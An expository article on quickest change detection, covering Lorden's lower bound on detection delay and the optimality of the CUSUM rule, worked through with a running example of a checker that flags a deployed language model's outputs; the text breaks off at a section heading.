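# Lorden's bound on detection delay, the optimality of CUSUM, and what they mean for monitoring AI systems

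## The problem of detecting a change while data arrive

Sequential change detection, or quickest change detection, is the branch of statistics concerned with detecting a change in a process while observations of it are still arriving. The process may change at some unknown moment, and after each observation the monitor must either raise an alarm or wait for more data. Quality engineers use such methods to catch a machine that has gone out of adjustment, and epidemiologists use them to catch the start of an outbreak. An analyst searching a finished record for a past change can use data from both sides of it, but a monitor has to act before most of the later data exist.

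In *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution* (1971), Gary Lorden worked out the limit on how quickly any monitor can react to a change in the worst case if its false alarms must be rare. He also showed that CUSUM (short for cumulative sum), a simple rule that the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, approaches this limit as false alarms become rarer. In 1986 George Moustakides proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's measure. A deployed language model also produces a stream of observations that can change, for instance after an update, so the theory bears on how quickly a monitor could detect the change.

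### The stream, the change and the alarm

The observations are $X_1, X_2, X_3, \ldots$, and the change point $\nu$ is the number of the last observation before the change. Observations up to and including $X_\nu$ follow the pre-change distribution $f_0$, and later observations follow the post-change distribution $f_1$. If $\nu = 0$, the process had already changed when monitoring began, and if $\nu = \infty$, it never changes.

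The basic theory assumes that the monitor knows $f_0$ and $f_1$ but not $\nu$. It also assumes that the observations are independent, each with distribution $f_0$ before the change and $f_1$ after it.

The running example is a checker, which might be a small program or a second model, that reads each output of a language model and marks it as flagged or clean. It flags 2% of outputs before the change and 10% after. Each observation is therefore a yes or no, and a single flag is weak evidence of a change, since the checker also flags one in fifty outputs from the healthy model.

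The alarm time $T$ must be a stopping time, meaning that the decision to stop at observation $n$ may depend only on $X_1, \dots, X_n$. For example, "stop at the third flag" defines a stopping time, but "stop ten outputs before the third flag" does not, because the monitor would need to know future outputs. If $T \le \nu$, the alarm is false. If $T > \nu$, the monitor has detected the change with a delay of $T - \nu$ observations.

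### Why a fixed-size test falls short

A standard statistical test uses a number of observations fixed in advance and produces one decision. It can't detect a change at output 5,000 if it is applied only to the first 100 outputs. The obvious fix is to repeat the test on each following batch of 100 until a result indicates a change.

Change detection in industry began in much the same way. Shewhart's *Economic Control of Quality of Manufactured Product* (1931) presented the work on control limits he had begun about six years earlier at Bell Telephone Laboratories. He asked readers to write the letter *a* repeatedly and notice that no two were alike. He argued that a process in good order also varies, and that it is controlled if past experience lets the manufacturer predict the limits of the variation. A result outside those limits is a sign that the routine has broken down. The textbook chapter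 *Change Detection Algorithms*, by Basseville and Nikiforov, describes the resulting Shewhart chart as a test repeated on successive samples of fixed size, with an alarm at the end of the first sample that fails.

In the running example, a monitor could check outputs in batches of 100 and raise an alarm when a batch contains six or more flags. A healthy batch averages two flags and has a 1.5% chance of reaching six. A batch drawn wholly after the change averages ten and has a 94% chance of reaching six. These rates are reasonable for a single test, but over 100 healthy batches the chance of at least one false alarm is 79%. Clinical statisticians had the same problem when they wanted to check a trial's accumulating results more than once. Lai (2001), in *Sequential Analysis*, recounts how Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated in 1969 how much repeated looks raise the overall error rate above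 the nominal one.

Batching also discards evidence. Suppose one batch has only four flags, all in its last 30 outputs, and the next has four in its first 30. Eight flags in 60 outputs are cause for concern, since a healthy model would average 1.2. The batch rule raises no alarm, because it counts four flags in the first batch and then restarts from zero. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, call this the chart's "information loss" and note that it is most harmful when the change is small.

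Smaller batches or a lower limit would raise the alarm sooner but cause more false alarms. No rule can avoid this tradeoff, because any run of outputs that can follow the change can also occur without it, only less often. Reacting quickly means relying on short runs, which are misleading more often than long ones. Xie and colleagues illustrate this with CUSUM on normally distributed data whose mean shifts from 0 to 0.1, a tenth of a standard deviation, at observation 500. With an alarm threshold of 2, CUSUM detects the shift 60 observations after it occurs, but with a threshold of 1 it raises a false alarm at observation 112.

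Neither number is an average. *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) plots a shift of the same size with a different rule and a different random sequence, and detection takes about 500 observations. A single plot like this isn't enough to rank rules, which requires a measure of evidence and an agreed way of averaging.

### The evidence in one observation

The measure of evidence is the log-likelihood ratio,

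$$Z = \log \frac{f_1(x)}{f_0(x)},$$

the logarithm of how much more probable the observation $x$ is after the change than before it. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. For a flag, $Z = \log(0.10/0.02) = \log 5 \approx +1.609$. For a clean output, $Z = \log(0.90/0.98) \approx -0.085$. A flag therefore counts strongly for a change, a clean output counts weakly against it, and about 19 clean outputs cancel one flag. For independent observations the evidence adds up. The eight flags and 52 clean outputs above come to about 8.4 nats, which means that those 60 outputs are some 4,700 times as probable at the 10% rate as at the 2% rate.

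The average of $Z$ after the change is the information number $I$, also known as the Kullback-Leibler divergence of $f_1$ from $f_0$. In the example

$$I = 0.10 \times 1.609 + 0.90 \times (-0.085) \approx 0.0843 \text{ nats per output}.$$

This number is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. It determines how fast evidence of a change accumulates. Gathering evidence of 1,000 to 1, or 6.9 nats, takes roughly $6.9/0.0843 \approx 82$ outputs from the changed model. Before the change, the average of $Z$ is negative, here about $-0.0513$. A running sum of the $Z$ values therefore drifts downward before the change and upward after it, and nearly every method in the field is designed to detect that reversal.

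Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test of 1943 adds up $Z$ after each observation and stops when the sum reaches an upper or a lower limit. Lai traces the test to the wartime demand for more efficient testing of anti-aircraft gunnery. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with the same error probabilities needs fewer observations on average, whichever of the two distributions is true.

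But Wald's test assumes that all the data come from a single distribution. Run on a healthy model, it soon reaches the lower limit and stops with a verdict of no change, so it misses a change the following week. Removing the lower limit does not help. After 10,000 healthy outputs the sum is near $-513$, and the changed model would take about 6,100 outputs just to bring it back to zero. In 1954 Page proposed restarting the test whenever it ends with a verdict of no change. With the lower limit at zero, this amounts to resetting the sum to zero whenever it turns negative.

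### Measuring false alarms and delay

A monitor that runs indefinitely cannot limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm if it must also react to a change within a bounded average time, whatever it has already recorded. At every stage, some run of future outputs must set it off, and a healthy model will sooner or later produce such a run by chance, so the probability of an eventual false alarm is 1.

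Page and Lorden therefore worked with the mean time to false alarm, $\gamma = E_\infty[T]$, which is the expected number of observations before an alarm when no change ever happens. It is also called the average run length, or ARL. In the batch rule, each healthy batch sets off an alarm with probability 0.0155, so the mean time to false alarm is about 64.6 batches, or 6,460 outputs. The chance of a false alarm before that point is about 63%. Polunchenko and Tartakovsky (2011), in *State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection*, consider the mean an acceptable summary for independent data, because the false-alarm times of the popular rules are close to exponential when $\gamma$ is large, and the mean then determines the whole distribution. They warn that this may fail when the data are dependent.

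Delay is harder to measure, because it depends on when the change comes. *Beyond boundaries*, Bartroff and Tartakovsky's (2024) survey of Lorden's work, points out that Page considered only a change at the very start. For a given mean time to false alarm, no rule is fastest at every change point, because a rule can always be made faster at one point by making it slower at others. For example, a rule might do nothing for 5,000 outputs and then raise an alarm at the first flag. Its mean time to false alarm exceeds 5,000 outputs. If the change comes exactly at output 5,000, the rule reacts within ten outputs on average, but if the change comes at the start, the delay is over 5,000.

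Lorden, then at Caltech and in contact with engineers at the nearby Jet Propulsion Laboratory, answered this by judging a rule at its worst. The Lorden delay of a rule $T$ is

$$\sup_{0 \le \nu < \infty} \; \operatorname{ess\,sup} \; E_\nu\big[(T-\nu)^+ \,\big|\, X_1, \dots, X_\nu\big].$$

The supremum on the left takes the worst case over all change points. The essential supremum then takes the worst case over all the data that could have arrived before the change, ignoring records of probability zero. The expectation averages $(T-\nu)^+$ over the observations after the change, with the earlier data held fixed. This quantity is the number of post-change observations up to and including the alarm, or zero if the alarm sounded before the change.

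The batch rule illustrates the two maximisations. If the change falls between two batches, the mean delay is 106 outputs. The worst change point comes about 70 outputs into a batch, and the worst record is one with no flag among those 70. The changed model reaches six flags in the remaining 30 outputs only about 7% of the time, so the alarm nearly always comes at the end of the next batch or later. The mean delay in this case is 128 outputs, which is the rule's Lorden delay. Such a record is not rare, since about one healthy batch in four begins with 70 clean outputs.

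Polunchenko and Tartakovsky find the criterion overly pessimistic because the worst cases for other rules hardly ever occur. They prefer a milder measure, from Pollak's *Optimal Detection of a Change in Distribution*, that averages over the data before the change.

Published formulas differ by one in how they number the change point and in how they count the delay. Here $\nu$ is the last observation before the change, and an alarm on the first observation after the change has a delay of 1. Lorden counted the delay in the same way but numbered the change point as the first observation after the change. Xie and colleagues use Lorden's numbering but count an alarm on that observation as a delay of 0.

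We can use both measures and the binomial distribution to calculate how much longer the batch rule takes to detect a change when it is set to raise fewer false alarms. The table shows the results for three versions of the rule.

| Flags that trigger the alarm, per 100 outputs | Mean time to false alarm (outputs) | Mean delay if the change falls between batches (outputs) | Lorden delay (outputs) |
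|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,970 | 102 | 118 |
| 6 | 6,460 | 106 | 128 |
| 8 | 107,000 | 126 | 161 |

In this example, going from five flags to eight makes false alarms about 55 times rarer but lengthens the Lorden delay by only a little more than a third. The delay stays above 100 in every row because the alarm can sound only at the end of a batch, and each new batch starts without the evidence from the last. CUSUM updates its sum at every output, so it doesn't have to wait for a batch to end.

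## How the CUSUM rule works

CUSUM keeps a single number, $W$, and updates it after each observation:

$$W_n = \max(0,\; W_{n-1} + Z_n), \qquad W_0 = 0.$$

$Z_n$ is the log-likelihood ratio of observation $n$. The monitor raises an alarm at the first $n$ for which $W_n \ge a$, where $a$ is the threshold. It can discard each observation after using it to update $W_n$, so the work per observation stays the same however long the monitor runs.

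### The most likely change point

Suppose first that the change, if it happened, came right after observation $k$. The evidence for a change is then $Z_{k+1} + \dots + Z_n$. Earlier observations don't count, because they follow $f_0$ whether or not the change happened. If $S_n$ is the sum of the log-likelihood ratios up to observation $n$, this evidence equals $S_n - S_k$.

In reality the monitor doesn't know $k$, so it uses the value that makes the evidence strongest:

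$$W_n = \max_{0 \le k \le n} (S_n - S_k) = S_n - \min_{0 \le k \le n} S_k.$$

The choice $k = n$ means that no change has happened yet, and it contributes a sum of zero, so $W_n$ is never negative. CUSUM measures how far the running sum has risen from its lowest point, so a long downward drift before the change doesn't delay the alarm.

Wang and Xie (2022), in *Sequential change-point detection*, show why computing the maximum requires storing only one number, rather than a list of candidates that grows with every output. The next observation adds the same $Z_{n+1}$ to every existing candidate's sum, so the leading candidate stays ahead of the others. Only the new candidate, $k = n+1$, can overtake it, and its sum is zero. The new maximum is therefore the larger of $W_n + Z_{n+1}$ and zero, which is the recursion.

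The maximisation also gives an estimate of when the change happened. At the alarm, the most likely change point is the last observation that left the sum at zero.

### A sequential test that restarts

The CUSUM rule is the same as Page's restarted version of Wald's test, with a lower limit of zero and an upper limit of $a$. It raises the alarm only when the sum reaches $a$.

The old test is discarded because a new one, starting from zero, would be ahead of it. If the lower limit were $-3$, for example, the old test's sum could be $-2$ when the change came, and it would have to gain 2 nats to get back to zero. A new test started at that moment would stay 2 nats ahead, because both tests add the same $Z$ from then on. *Change Detection Algorithms* notes that Page chose zero by intuition and that proofs came later.

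Lorden described the rule in a third way, which the same textbook explains. A new test starts at every observation and runs until it reaches an upper limit $a$, with no lower limit to end it sooner. CUSUM raises an alarm as soon as any of these parallel tests reaches $a$.

### A short run by hand

In the running example, each flagged output adds 1.609 to the sum and each clean output subtracts 0.085. The threshold is 5.3. The table shows the sum over 55 outputs.

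| Outputs | Observed | Sum afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 10 clean | 0 |
| 11 | flag | 1.609 |
| 12–30 | 19 clean | 0 |
| 31–39 | 9 clean | 0 |
| 40 | flag | 1.609 |
| 41–45 | 5 clean | 1.184 |
| 46 | flag | 2.793 |
| 47–49 | 3 clean | 2.538 |
| 50 | flag | 4.147 |
| 51–54 | 4 clean | 3.806 |
| 55 | flag | 5.416 (alarm) |

The 19 clean outputs after the flag at output 11 cancel it, so it does not affect the alarm. The next four flags arrive within 16 outputs and take the sum over the threshold. From a sum of zero, four flags raise the alarm if at most 13 clean outputs fall between them, and five flags raise it if at most 32 do. The estimated change point is output 39. By output 55, the batch rule would have counted only five flags, one short of its limit of six.

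### Setting the threshold

A betting argument gives a threshold that is always safe. Imagine that a new gambler arrives before each output with one coin and bets his whole fortune on that output and each later one. Each bet multiplies his fortune by $f_1(x)/f_0(x)$. While the model is healthy, the bets are fair, because a flag has probability 0.02 and multiplies the fortune by 5, and a clean output has probability 0.98 and multiplies it by about 0.918, which makes the average multiplier exactly 1.

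After $n$ outputs the gamblers have brought in $n$ coins between them, so their total fortune averages $n$ coins. For fair bets this also holds at CUSUM's alarm time, so the average total at the alarm equals $E_\infty[T]$, the mean time to false alarm. But $W_n$ is the logarithm of the largest single fortune whenever that fortune exceeds one coin. An alarm therefore means that some gambler holds at least $e^a$ coins, and the total can't be smaller than that. Hence

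$$E_\infty[T] \ge e^a,$$

and the choice $a = \log \gamma$ guarantees a mean time to false alarm of at least $\gamma$. Veeravalli and Banerjee use the same property of the total to set the threshold for the Shiryaev-Roberts rule, a relative of CUSUM that tracks the total fortune in place of the largest one.

The guarantee can be very conservative. In the running example, counting 19 points for a flag and $-1$ for a clean output reproduces the rule almost exactly. The sum then has only a few dozen possible values, so a set of linear equations gives the mean times. With the threshold at $\log 6{,}460 \approx 8.77$, the mean time to false alarm is about 217,000 outputs, or 34 times the target. Detection takes about 99 outputs on average if the change comes at the start.

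The bound is loose partly because it counts only the luckiest gambler. A gambler who arrived one clean output earlier has 92% of his fortune, one who arrived two clean outputs earlier has 84%, and the fortunes of a long run of such gamblers add up to about 12 times the largest. The bound is also loose because the last flag before the alarm can carry the sum well past the threshold $a$, an excess called overshoot. Bartroff and Tartakovsky similarly call Wald's own inequalities for sequential tests very imprecise.

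A threshold of 5.3 meets the target of 6,460 outputs, which is the six-flag batch rule's mean time to false alarm. CUSUM then has a mean time to false alarm of about 6,660 outputs and a mean delay of about 58 outputs for a change at the start. The batch rule's Lorden delay is more than twice as long. Moustakides's theorem shows that no rule with CUSUM's mean time to false alarm has a shorter Lorden delay.

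### Formulas corrected for overshoot

Solving linear equations for each threshold gives no feel for how delay and false alarms depend on it. Two approximations do, and both come from keeping track of the resets. Let $L$ be the total amount by which resets have raised the sum before the alarm, so that $W_T = S_T + L$. Wald's identity states that the mean of $S_T$ equals the mean of one step times the mean number of steps. The mean step is $I$ after the change and $-D(f_0\|f_1)$ before it, where $D(f_0\|f_1)$ is the divergence taken in the other direction, 0.0513 in the running example. Write $b$ for the level that the sum effectively has to reach, which is somewhat above $a$. Then

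$$I \cdot E_0[T] = b - E_0[L], \qquad D(f_0\|f_1) \cdot E_\infty[T] = E_\infty[L] - b.$$

Only the mean of $L$ is missing. If the sum moves in small steps, it is $1 - e^{-b}$ after the change and $e^b - 1$ before it. The second figure is so much larger because a sum that drifts downward keeps hitting zero, and after each small reset it has only a tiny chance of climbing all the way to $b$ before it returns. Substituting the two means gives

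$$E_\infty[T] \approx \frac{e^b - b - 1}{D(f_0\|f_1)}, \qquad E_0[T] \approx \frac{b + e^{-b} - 1}{I}.$$

Raising the threshold by one nat therefore multiplies the mean time to false alarm by about $e$, or 2.7, and adds about $1/I$ observations to the delay, which is about 12 outputs in the running example.

The corrected threshold $b$ depends on the size of the steps. David Siegmund worked out a standard case in 1985, in which the observations are normal with standard deviation 1 and the mean moves from 0 to 1. The log-likelihood ratio is then simply $Z = x - \tfrac12$. Quality engineers call the subtracted number the reference value, and the lecture slides *Statistical Process Control* (2026) give the general rule of half the shift one wants to detect. For normal steps, the correction is about 0.583 standard deviations at each end of the climb. One is for the overshoot at the threshold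 and the other for the matching jump below zero at a reset, so $b = a + 1.166$ here. Both $I$ and $D(f_0\|f_1)$ equal $\tfrac12$. With $a = 5$,

$$E_\infty[T] \approx \frac{e^{6.166} - 7.166}{0.5} \approx 938, \qquad E_0[T] \approx \frac{5.166 + 0.002}{0.5} \approx 10.3.$$

This CUSUM raises a false alarm about once every 938 observations and detects the shift in about ten. It is one-sided, so it detects only increases. Running a second CUSUM alongside it to detect decreases cuts the mean time to false alarm by about half, to about 469 observations.

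*Online change-point detection for a transient change* (Noonan, 2021) lists false-alarm times for the same normal case, so both the guarantee and Siegmund's formula can be tested against them.

| Threshold $a$ | Guaranteed minimum, $e^a$ | Siegmund's formula | Value Noonan lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.23 | 9.3 | 51 | 50 |
| 2.85 | 17.3 | 101 | 100 |
| 4.39 | 80.7 | 505 | 500 |
| 5.07 | 159 | 1,008 | 1,000 |
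| 6.67 | 788 | 5,040 | 5,000 |

The formula is within about 2% in every row, while the guarantee is too low by a factor of five or six. Someone who wanted 500 observations between false alarms and set $a = \log 500 \approx 6.21$ would get about 3,190. By the same formulas, the delay would be 12.8 observations, compared with 9.1 at the threshold that gives 500.

Designers of control charts still use the formula. *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of the CUSUM chart* (2024) adopts it mainly for its simplicity. *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (2009) describes Siegmund's approximations as fairly accurate when the shift is small. For normal data, software such as the routine described in R Documentation's *Compute ARLs of CUSUM control charts* solves the underlying integral equation numerically, so designers don't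 have to rely on the approximation for a final setting.

The figure of 1.166 doesn't apply to the flags, whose steps are large upward and small downward. But a single corrected threshold, $b = 5.85$, still works well in both formulas. It reproduces the mean time to false alarm of 6,660 outputs and gives a detection delay of 57.6 outputs, about one less than the linear equations give.

### Why a sum of zero is the worst case

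The delays above all assume that the change comes at the very start, when the sum is zero. For CUSUM, they are the same as the delays under Lorden's measure, which takes the worst case over all change points and all earlier data, so the worst case doesn't have to be calculated separately.

If the rule runs twice on the same post-change outputs, once from zero and once from a higher value, both sums add the same $Z$ at each output and both reset at zero, so the one that started higher never falls below the other. It therefore reaches the threshold at the same output or sooner. Earlier data affect the delay only through the value of the sum when the change comes, and that value is never below zero, so starting from zero is the worst case. The average delay from a fresh start is therefore the Lorden delay. Veeravalli and Banerjee point out that this is convenient for simulation, because there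 is no need to search over change points and past records.

The worst case is also an ordinary one. In the running example the sum is at zero after about 61% of healthy outputs. If the change comes long after monitoring began, the average delay is about 55 outputs, compared with 58 in the worst case. For this rule, at least, the charge that Lorden's criterion is too pessimistic makes little practical difference. (For normal data, a routine in R Documentation's *Compute steady-state ARLs of CUSUM control charts* calculates the long-run average.)

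### When false alarms arrive

Even with a mean time to false alarm of 6,660 outputs, the first false alarm on a healthy model often comes within the first few thousand. Each time the sum returns to zero, the rule starts over, and earlier outputs have no effect on what happens next. In the running example, a flag lifts the sum off zero about once in 80 healthy outputs, and about one such climb in 83 reaches 5.3 before the sum returns to zero. Each climb, including the first, has the same small chance of ending in a false alarm.

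The waiting time in such a lottery is close to exponential:

$$P_\infty(T \le t) \approx 1 - e^{-t/\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma = 6{,}660$, the chance of a false alarm in the first 1,000 outputs is about 14%. Half of all false alarms come before output 4,600, and about one run in twenty passes output 20,000 without a false alarm. The approximation is slightly off at the beginning, since the sum can't reach the threshold in fewer than four outputs.

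An operator who cares about a particular period should therefore choose an acceptable false alarm probability for that period and calculate $\gamma$ from it. Suppose the chance of a false alarm in the first 1,000 outputs must be no more than 1%. By the exponential formula, $\gamma$ must then be about 99,500, which is 15 times the earlier figure. The threshold must rise by $\log 15 \approx 2.7$ nats to about 8, and the Lorden delay grows from 58 outputs to about 91.

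### Single observations and moving averages

The simplest alternative to CUSUM is to raise an alarm whenever a single observation is extreme enough. This does not work with flags, because the first flag from a healthy model would set off the alarm. With normally distributed data it works but is slow. In Siegmund's case, an alarm on any observation above 3.07 has about the same mean time to false alarm as CUSUM with $a = 5$. After the mean moves to 1, the single-observation rule takes about 52 observations on average to detect the shift, while CUSUM takes about ten.

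Xie and colleagues cite a result of Pollak and Krieger that, for a given rate of false alarms, the single-observation rule maximises the chance of an alarm on the first changed observation. In the normal example this chance is about 2%. CUSUM starting from zero would raise an alarm that early only if the observation were 5.5 or more, which has a probability of about three in a million. A 2% chance is still little protection, though it may matter more than the average delay if a change does all its damage at once.

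A finite moving average adds up the log-likelihood ratios of the last $N$ observations, while an exponentially weighted one includes all observations so far but gives older ones progressively less weight. Kar, Mehrotra and Varshney (2009), in *Approximation of Average Run Length of Moving Sum Algorithms Using Multivariate Probabilities*, attribute the popularity of moving sums to their intuitive appeal and good performance, and add that calculating their mean time to false alarm usually requires numerical methods.

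A fixed window is hard to use because someone has to choose its length in advance. Suppose the changed model produces a flag at every tenth output. A window of 30 outputs then always contains three flags, however long the change lasts. About 2% of 30-output windows from a healthy model contain three or more, so a limit of three would cause frequent false alarms, and a limit of four would never detect this change. The CUSUM statistic gains about 0.84 nats with every ten outputs and passes its alarm threshold of 5.3 at the sixth flag. A window of 200 outputs can hide a short cluster of flags. A healthy model produces four flags on average in a window that long, so the cluster of four that set off the alarm in the hand-run example would hardly show.

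*Change Detection Algorithms* describes CUSUM as a sum over a sliding window of random size. The window starts after the last reset, so it grows as evidence of a change accumulates and returns to zero length when that evidence is gone and the sum resets. This works well for a permanent change, which the basic theory assumes. Noonan shows that if the process returns to normal after a known number of observations, the likelihood argument leads to a moving sum with a window of that length.

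## Lorden's lower bound on detection delay

CUSUM, control charts and moving sums are only a few of the rules a monitor could follow. Lorden's theorem applies to every stopping time, including rules that nobody has thought of yet. It gives the smallest Lorden delay that any of them can have if its mean time to false alarm is at least $\gamma$:

$$\inf_{T:\,E_\infty[T]\ge\gamma}\;\sup_{\nu\ge 0}\;\operatorname{ess\,sup}\;E_\nu\big[(T-\nu)^+\,\big|\,X_1,\dots,X_\nu\big] \;=\; \frac{\log\gamma}{I}\,\big(1+o(1)\big) \qquad (\gamma\to\infty).$$

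The infimum runs over all rules that meet the false-alarm requirement, and the expression after it is the Lorden delay. Here $\log\gamma$ is the natural logarithm, $I$ is the information number in nats per observation, and $o(1)$ tends to zero as $\gamma$ grows. The theorem assumes independent observations, known distributions $f_0$ and $f_1$, and a positive, finite $I$.

In the abstract of his 1971 paper, Lorden called the rules he proposed "asymptotically optimal in an appropriate sense", meaning that the ratio of a rule's delay to the smallest possible delay tends to 1 as $\gamma$ grows. Statisticians now call such rules, including CUSUM, first-order optimal.

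### Where the formula comes from

A healthy model sometimes produces a run of outputs that looks like a change. The probability that the evidence for a change, counted from a given output, ever reaches $c$ nats is at most $e^{-c}$. If a monitor raises an alarm at $c$ nats, the expected number of misleading runs among $\gamma$ healthy outputs is therefore at most $\gamma e^{-c}$, since a run can start at any of them. Keeping this number near one requires a threshold of about $c = \log\gamma$. After the change, each output adds $I$ nats of evidence on average, so detection takes about $\log\gamma/I$ outputs.

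In the running example $I$ is 0.0843 nats, so for $\gamma = 10{,}000$ the formula gives

$$\frac{\log 10{,}000}{0.0843} = \frac{9.21}{0.0843} \approx 109 \text{ outputs}.$$

Each tenfold reduction in false alarms adds $\log 10 \approx 2.3$ nats to the evidence required, and so about 27 outputs to the delay. Squaring $\gamma$, from one false alarm in 10,000 outputs to one in 100 million, doubles the delay given by the formula.

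The minimum detection delay grows with the logarithm of the mean time between false alarms. Each extra nat of evidence required for an alarm makes a misleading run in healthy data about 2.7 times rarer, while doubling the length of a healthy stream only doubles the number of places where such a run could begin. Doubling the time between false alarms therefore requires only about 0.7 nats more evidence.

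The information number $I$ affects the delay much more than the false-alarm rate does. If the change raised the flag rate from 2% to 4% instead of 10%, $I$ would be only 0.0079 nats. The formula would then give a delay of about 1,160 outputs at $\gamma = 10{,}000$, and each tenfold reduction in false alarms would add 290 more. An operator who wants faster detection will therefore usually gain more from a better checker than from tolerating more false alarms.

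### A rule that reaches the bound

A proof of the theorem shows that some rule has a delay close to $\log\gamma/I$ and that no rule can do substantially better. Mei (2003), in *Asymptotically Optimal Methods for Sequential Change-Point Detection*, a thesis that Lorden supervised, describes this two-part argument as usual in the field, since exact optimality has been proved only for the simplest problems.

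For the first half, Lorden found a way to turn a hypothesis test into a change detector. The ingredient is a one-sided test, which either stops and declares that the data come from $f_1$ or runs forever. Let $\tau$ be the time at which it stops, and suppose that on healthy data it ever stops with probability at most $\alpha$. The monitor starts a fresh copy of the test at every observation and raises an alarm as soon as any copy stops. If $\tau^*$ is the time of that alarm, then

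$$E_\infty[\tau^*] \ge \frac{1}{\alpha} \qquad\text{and}\qquad E_0[\tau^*] \le E_0[\tau],$$

which is how Bartroff and Tartakovsky restate the result.

We can prove the first inequality by counting alarms. Suppose a healthy model runs forever, and after each alarm the monitor discards all its copies of the test and starts again. Each alarm comes from a copy that started after the previous alarm, so no two alarms share a starting point. There are therefore at most as many alarms as starting points from which a copy would eventually stop. In the long run, these starting points make up at most a fraction $\alpha$ of all outputs, and alarms come once every $E_\infty[\tau^*]$ outputs on average, so $1/E_\infty[\tau^*] \le \alpha$.

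The copies share most of their data, so the law of large numbers for independent events doesn't apply to that long-run fraction. Ergodic theory does cover long-run averages of dependent sequences, and Veeravalli and Banerjee report that Lorden used it for this step. The gambling argument in the previous section gave the same guarantee for CUSUM, but Lorden's argument works for any one-sided test.

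The second inequality holds because one copy starts at the first output, and the alarm comes no later than when that copy stops. The same reasoning bounds the Lorden delay. Wherever the change comes, one copy starts at the first changed output. That copy uses no earlier data, so it takes $E_0[\tau]$ outputs on average to stop, whatever came before.

It remains to choose the test. Let it add up log-likelihood ratios and stop when the sum $S_n$ reaches $a = \log\gamma$. Any sequence of outputs that stops it is at least $e^a$ times as probable under $f_1$ as under $f_0$. Under $f_1$ the probabilities of all such sequences add up to at most 1, so under $f_0$ they add up to at most $e^{-a}$. Mei states this as Wald's likelihood ratio identity,

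$$P_\infty(\tau<\infty) = E_0\big[e^{-S_\tau};\,\tau<\infty\big] \le e^{-a} = \frac{1}{\gamma}.$$

The combined rule therefore has a mean time to false alarm of at least $\gamma$. It is CUSUM with threshold $a$, in the parallel-test form that Lorden used.

By Wald's identity for sums, $I \cdot E_0[\tau]$ equals $a$ plus the average overshoot. If a single observation can add at most $z$ nats, the overshoot is at most $z$, so

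$$\frac{a}{I} \le E_0[\tau] \le \frac{a+z}{I}.$$

*Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (Ram and Ramdas, 2026) uses a bound of this form. In the running example, $z$ is 1.609, the value of one flag, and for $\gamma = 10{,}000$ the two limits are 109 and 128 outputs. At this value of $\gamma$, CUSUM with threshold $\log 10{,}000$ is guaranteed to have a Lorden delay of at most 128 outputs. As $\gamma$ grows, $z$ becomes negligible beside $\log\gamma$. So does the average overshoot when the steps have no upper limit, as long as $I$ is finite.

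### Why no rule can do much better

The second half has to cover every possible rule, so it can't rely on the details of any particular one. Most authors now use an argument from Lai's 1998 work, which extends the theorem to dependent data. It is a change-of-measure argument, which means it calculates probabilities after the change by reweighting probabilities from before it. Ram and Ramdas give a complete version that also allows for some uncertainty about the pre-change distribution.

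The first step is to find a stretch in which a false alarm is unlikely. Take any rule $T$ with a mean time to false alarm of at least $\gamma$, and divide the stream into blocks of $m$ outputs. On a healthy model, the rule gets through at least $\gamma/m$ blocks on average, counting the one with the alarm, but the alarm itself falls in only one of them. Let $y_r$ be the probability that the rule reaches block $r$ without an alarm and $x_r$ the probability that its alarm falls in that block. Then

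$$\sum_r x_r \le 1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_r y_r \ge \frac{\gamma}{m}.$$

If $x_r$ were larger than $(m/\gamma)\,y_r$ in every block that the rule can reach, the first sum would exceed 1. So there must be a block in which it isn't. Call the last output before that block $\nu$. Then

$$P_\infty(T \le \nu+m \mid T>\nu) \le \frac{m}{\gamma}.$$

Now suppose the change comes right after output $\nu$, where the rule is least prepared for it. The change makes some runs of outputs more likely, and for each run the factor is its likelihood ratio. A run with $c$ nats of evidence or less becomes at most $e^c$ times as likely as before. Runs with more evidence may gain more than that, but they can't contribute more than the probability that the changed model produces so much evidence within $m$ outputs. Adding the two contributions gives

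$$P_\nu(T \le \nu+m \mid T>\nu) \;\le\; e^{c}\,\frac{m}{\gamma} \;+\; P_0\Big(\max_{1\le j\le m} S_j > c\Big).$$

In the running example, let $\gamma = 10{,}000$, $m = 20$ and $c = 4$. In some block of 20 outputs, the chance of a false alarm is at most 0.2%. After the change, the chance of an alarm while the evidence is at most 4 nats is at most $e^4 \approx 55$ times that, or 11%. For the evidence to exceed 4 nats within 20 outputs, the changed model must produce either four flags, or three flags in the first 12 outputs, which has a probability of 17%. Adding the two, any rule has at most a 28% chance of raising an alarm in the first 20 outputs after this change, so its mean delay is at least 15 outputs.

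To prove the theorem, let both $m$ and $c$ grow with $\gamma$. Veeravalli and Banerjee give Lai's choice, which for a small positive number $\varepsilon$ is

$$m = (1-\varepsilon)\,\frac{\log\gamma}{I}, \qquad c = (1-\varepsilon^2)\log\gamma.$$

The first term on the right of the inequality becomes $m\,\gamma^{-\varepsilon^2}$. It tends to zero, because $m$ grows only as fast as $\log\gamma$. For the second term, note that $m$ changed outputs supply $mI = (1-\varepsilon)\log\gamma$ nats on average, while $c$ is larger than this by a factor of $1+\varepsilon$. By the law of large numbers, the average evidence per output settles at $I$, so the probability of exceeding the expected total by a fixed percentage also tends to zero. (The alarm may come anywhere in the block, which is why the inequality contains the maximum over $j$ and not only the final sum. The law covers the maximum as well.)

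When $\gamma$ is large, the alarm therefore almost never comes within $m$ outputs of this change, so the mean delay is at least $m$ times a factor that tends to 1 as $\gamma$ grows. Since $\varepsilon$ can be arbitrarily small, the delay can't stay below $\log\gamma/I$ by any fixed percentage.

This calculation averages over all the records on which the rule has not yet raised an alarm. The Lorden delay uses the worst record, where the delay is at least as long as the average, so the bound also applies to the Lorden delay. *Modeling and Quickest Detection of a Rapidly Approaching Object* (2023) shows this with a chain of inequalities, then describes a case in which the theorem may not apply. The signal from an approaching object gets stronger with every observation, so the evidence in each observation depends on how long ago the change happened, and no single $I$ describes it.

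The argument extends more easily to a monitor that chooses what to measure. *FAST* (2026) applies it to a system that decides at each moment which part of a signal to observe. The bound has the same form, with $I$ replaced by the largest information number achievable with any choice of measurement.

### Lorden's own proof

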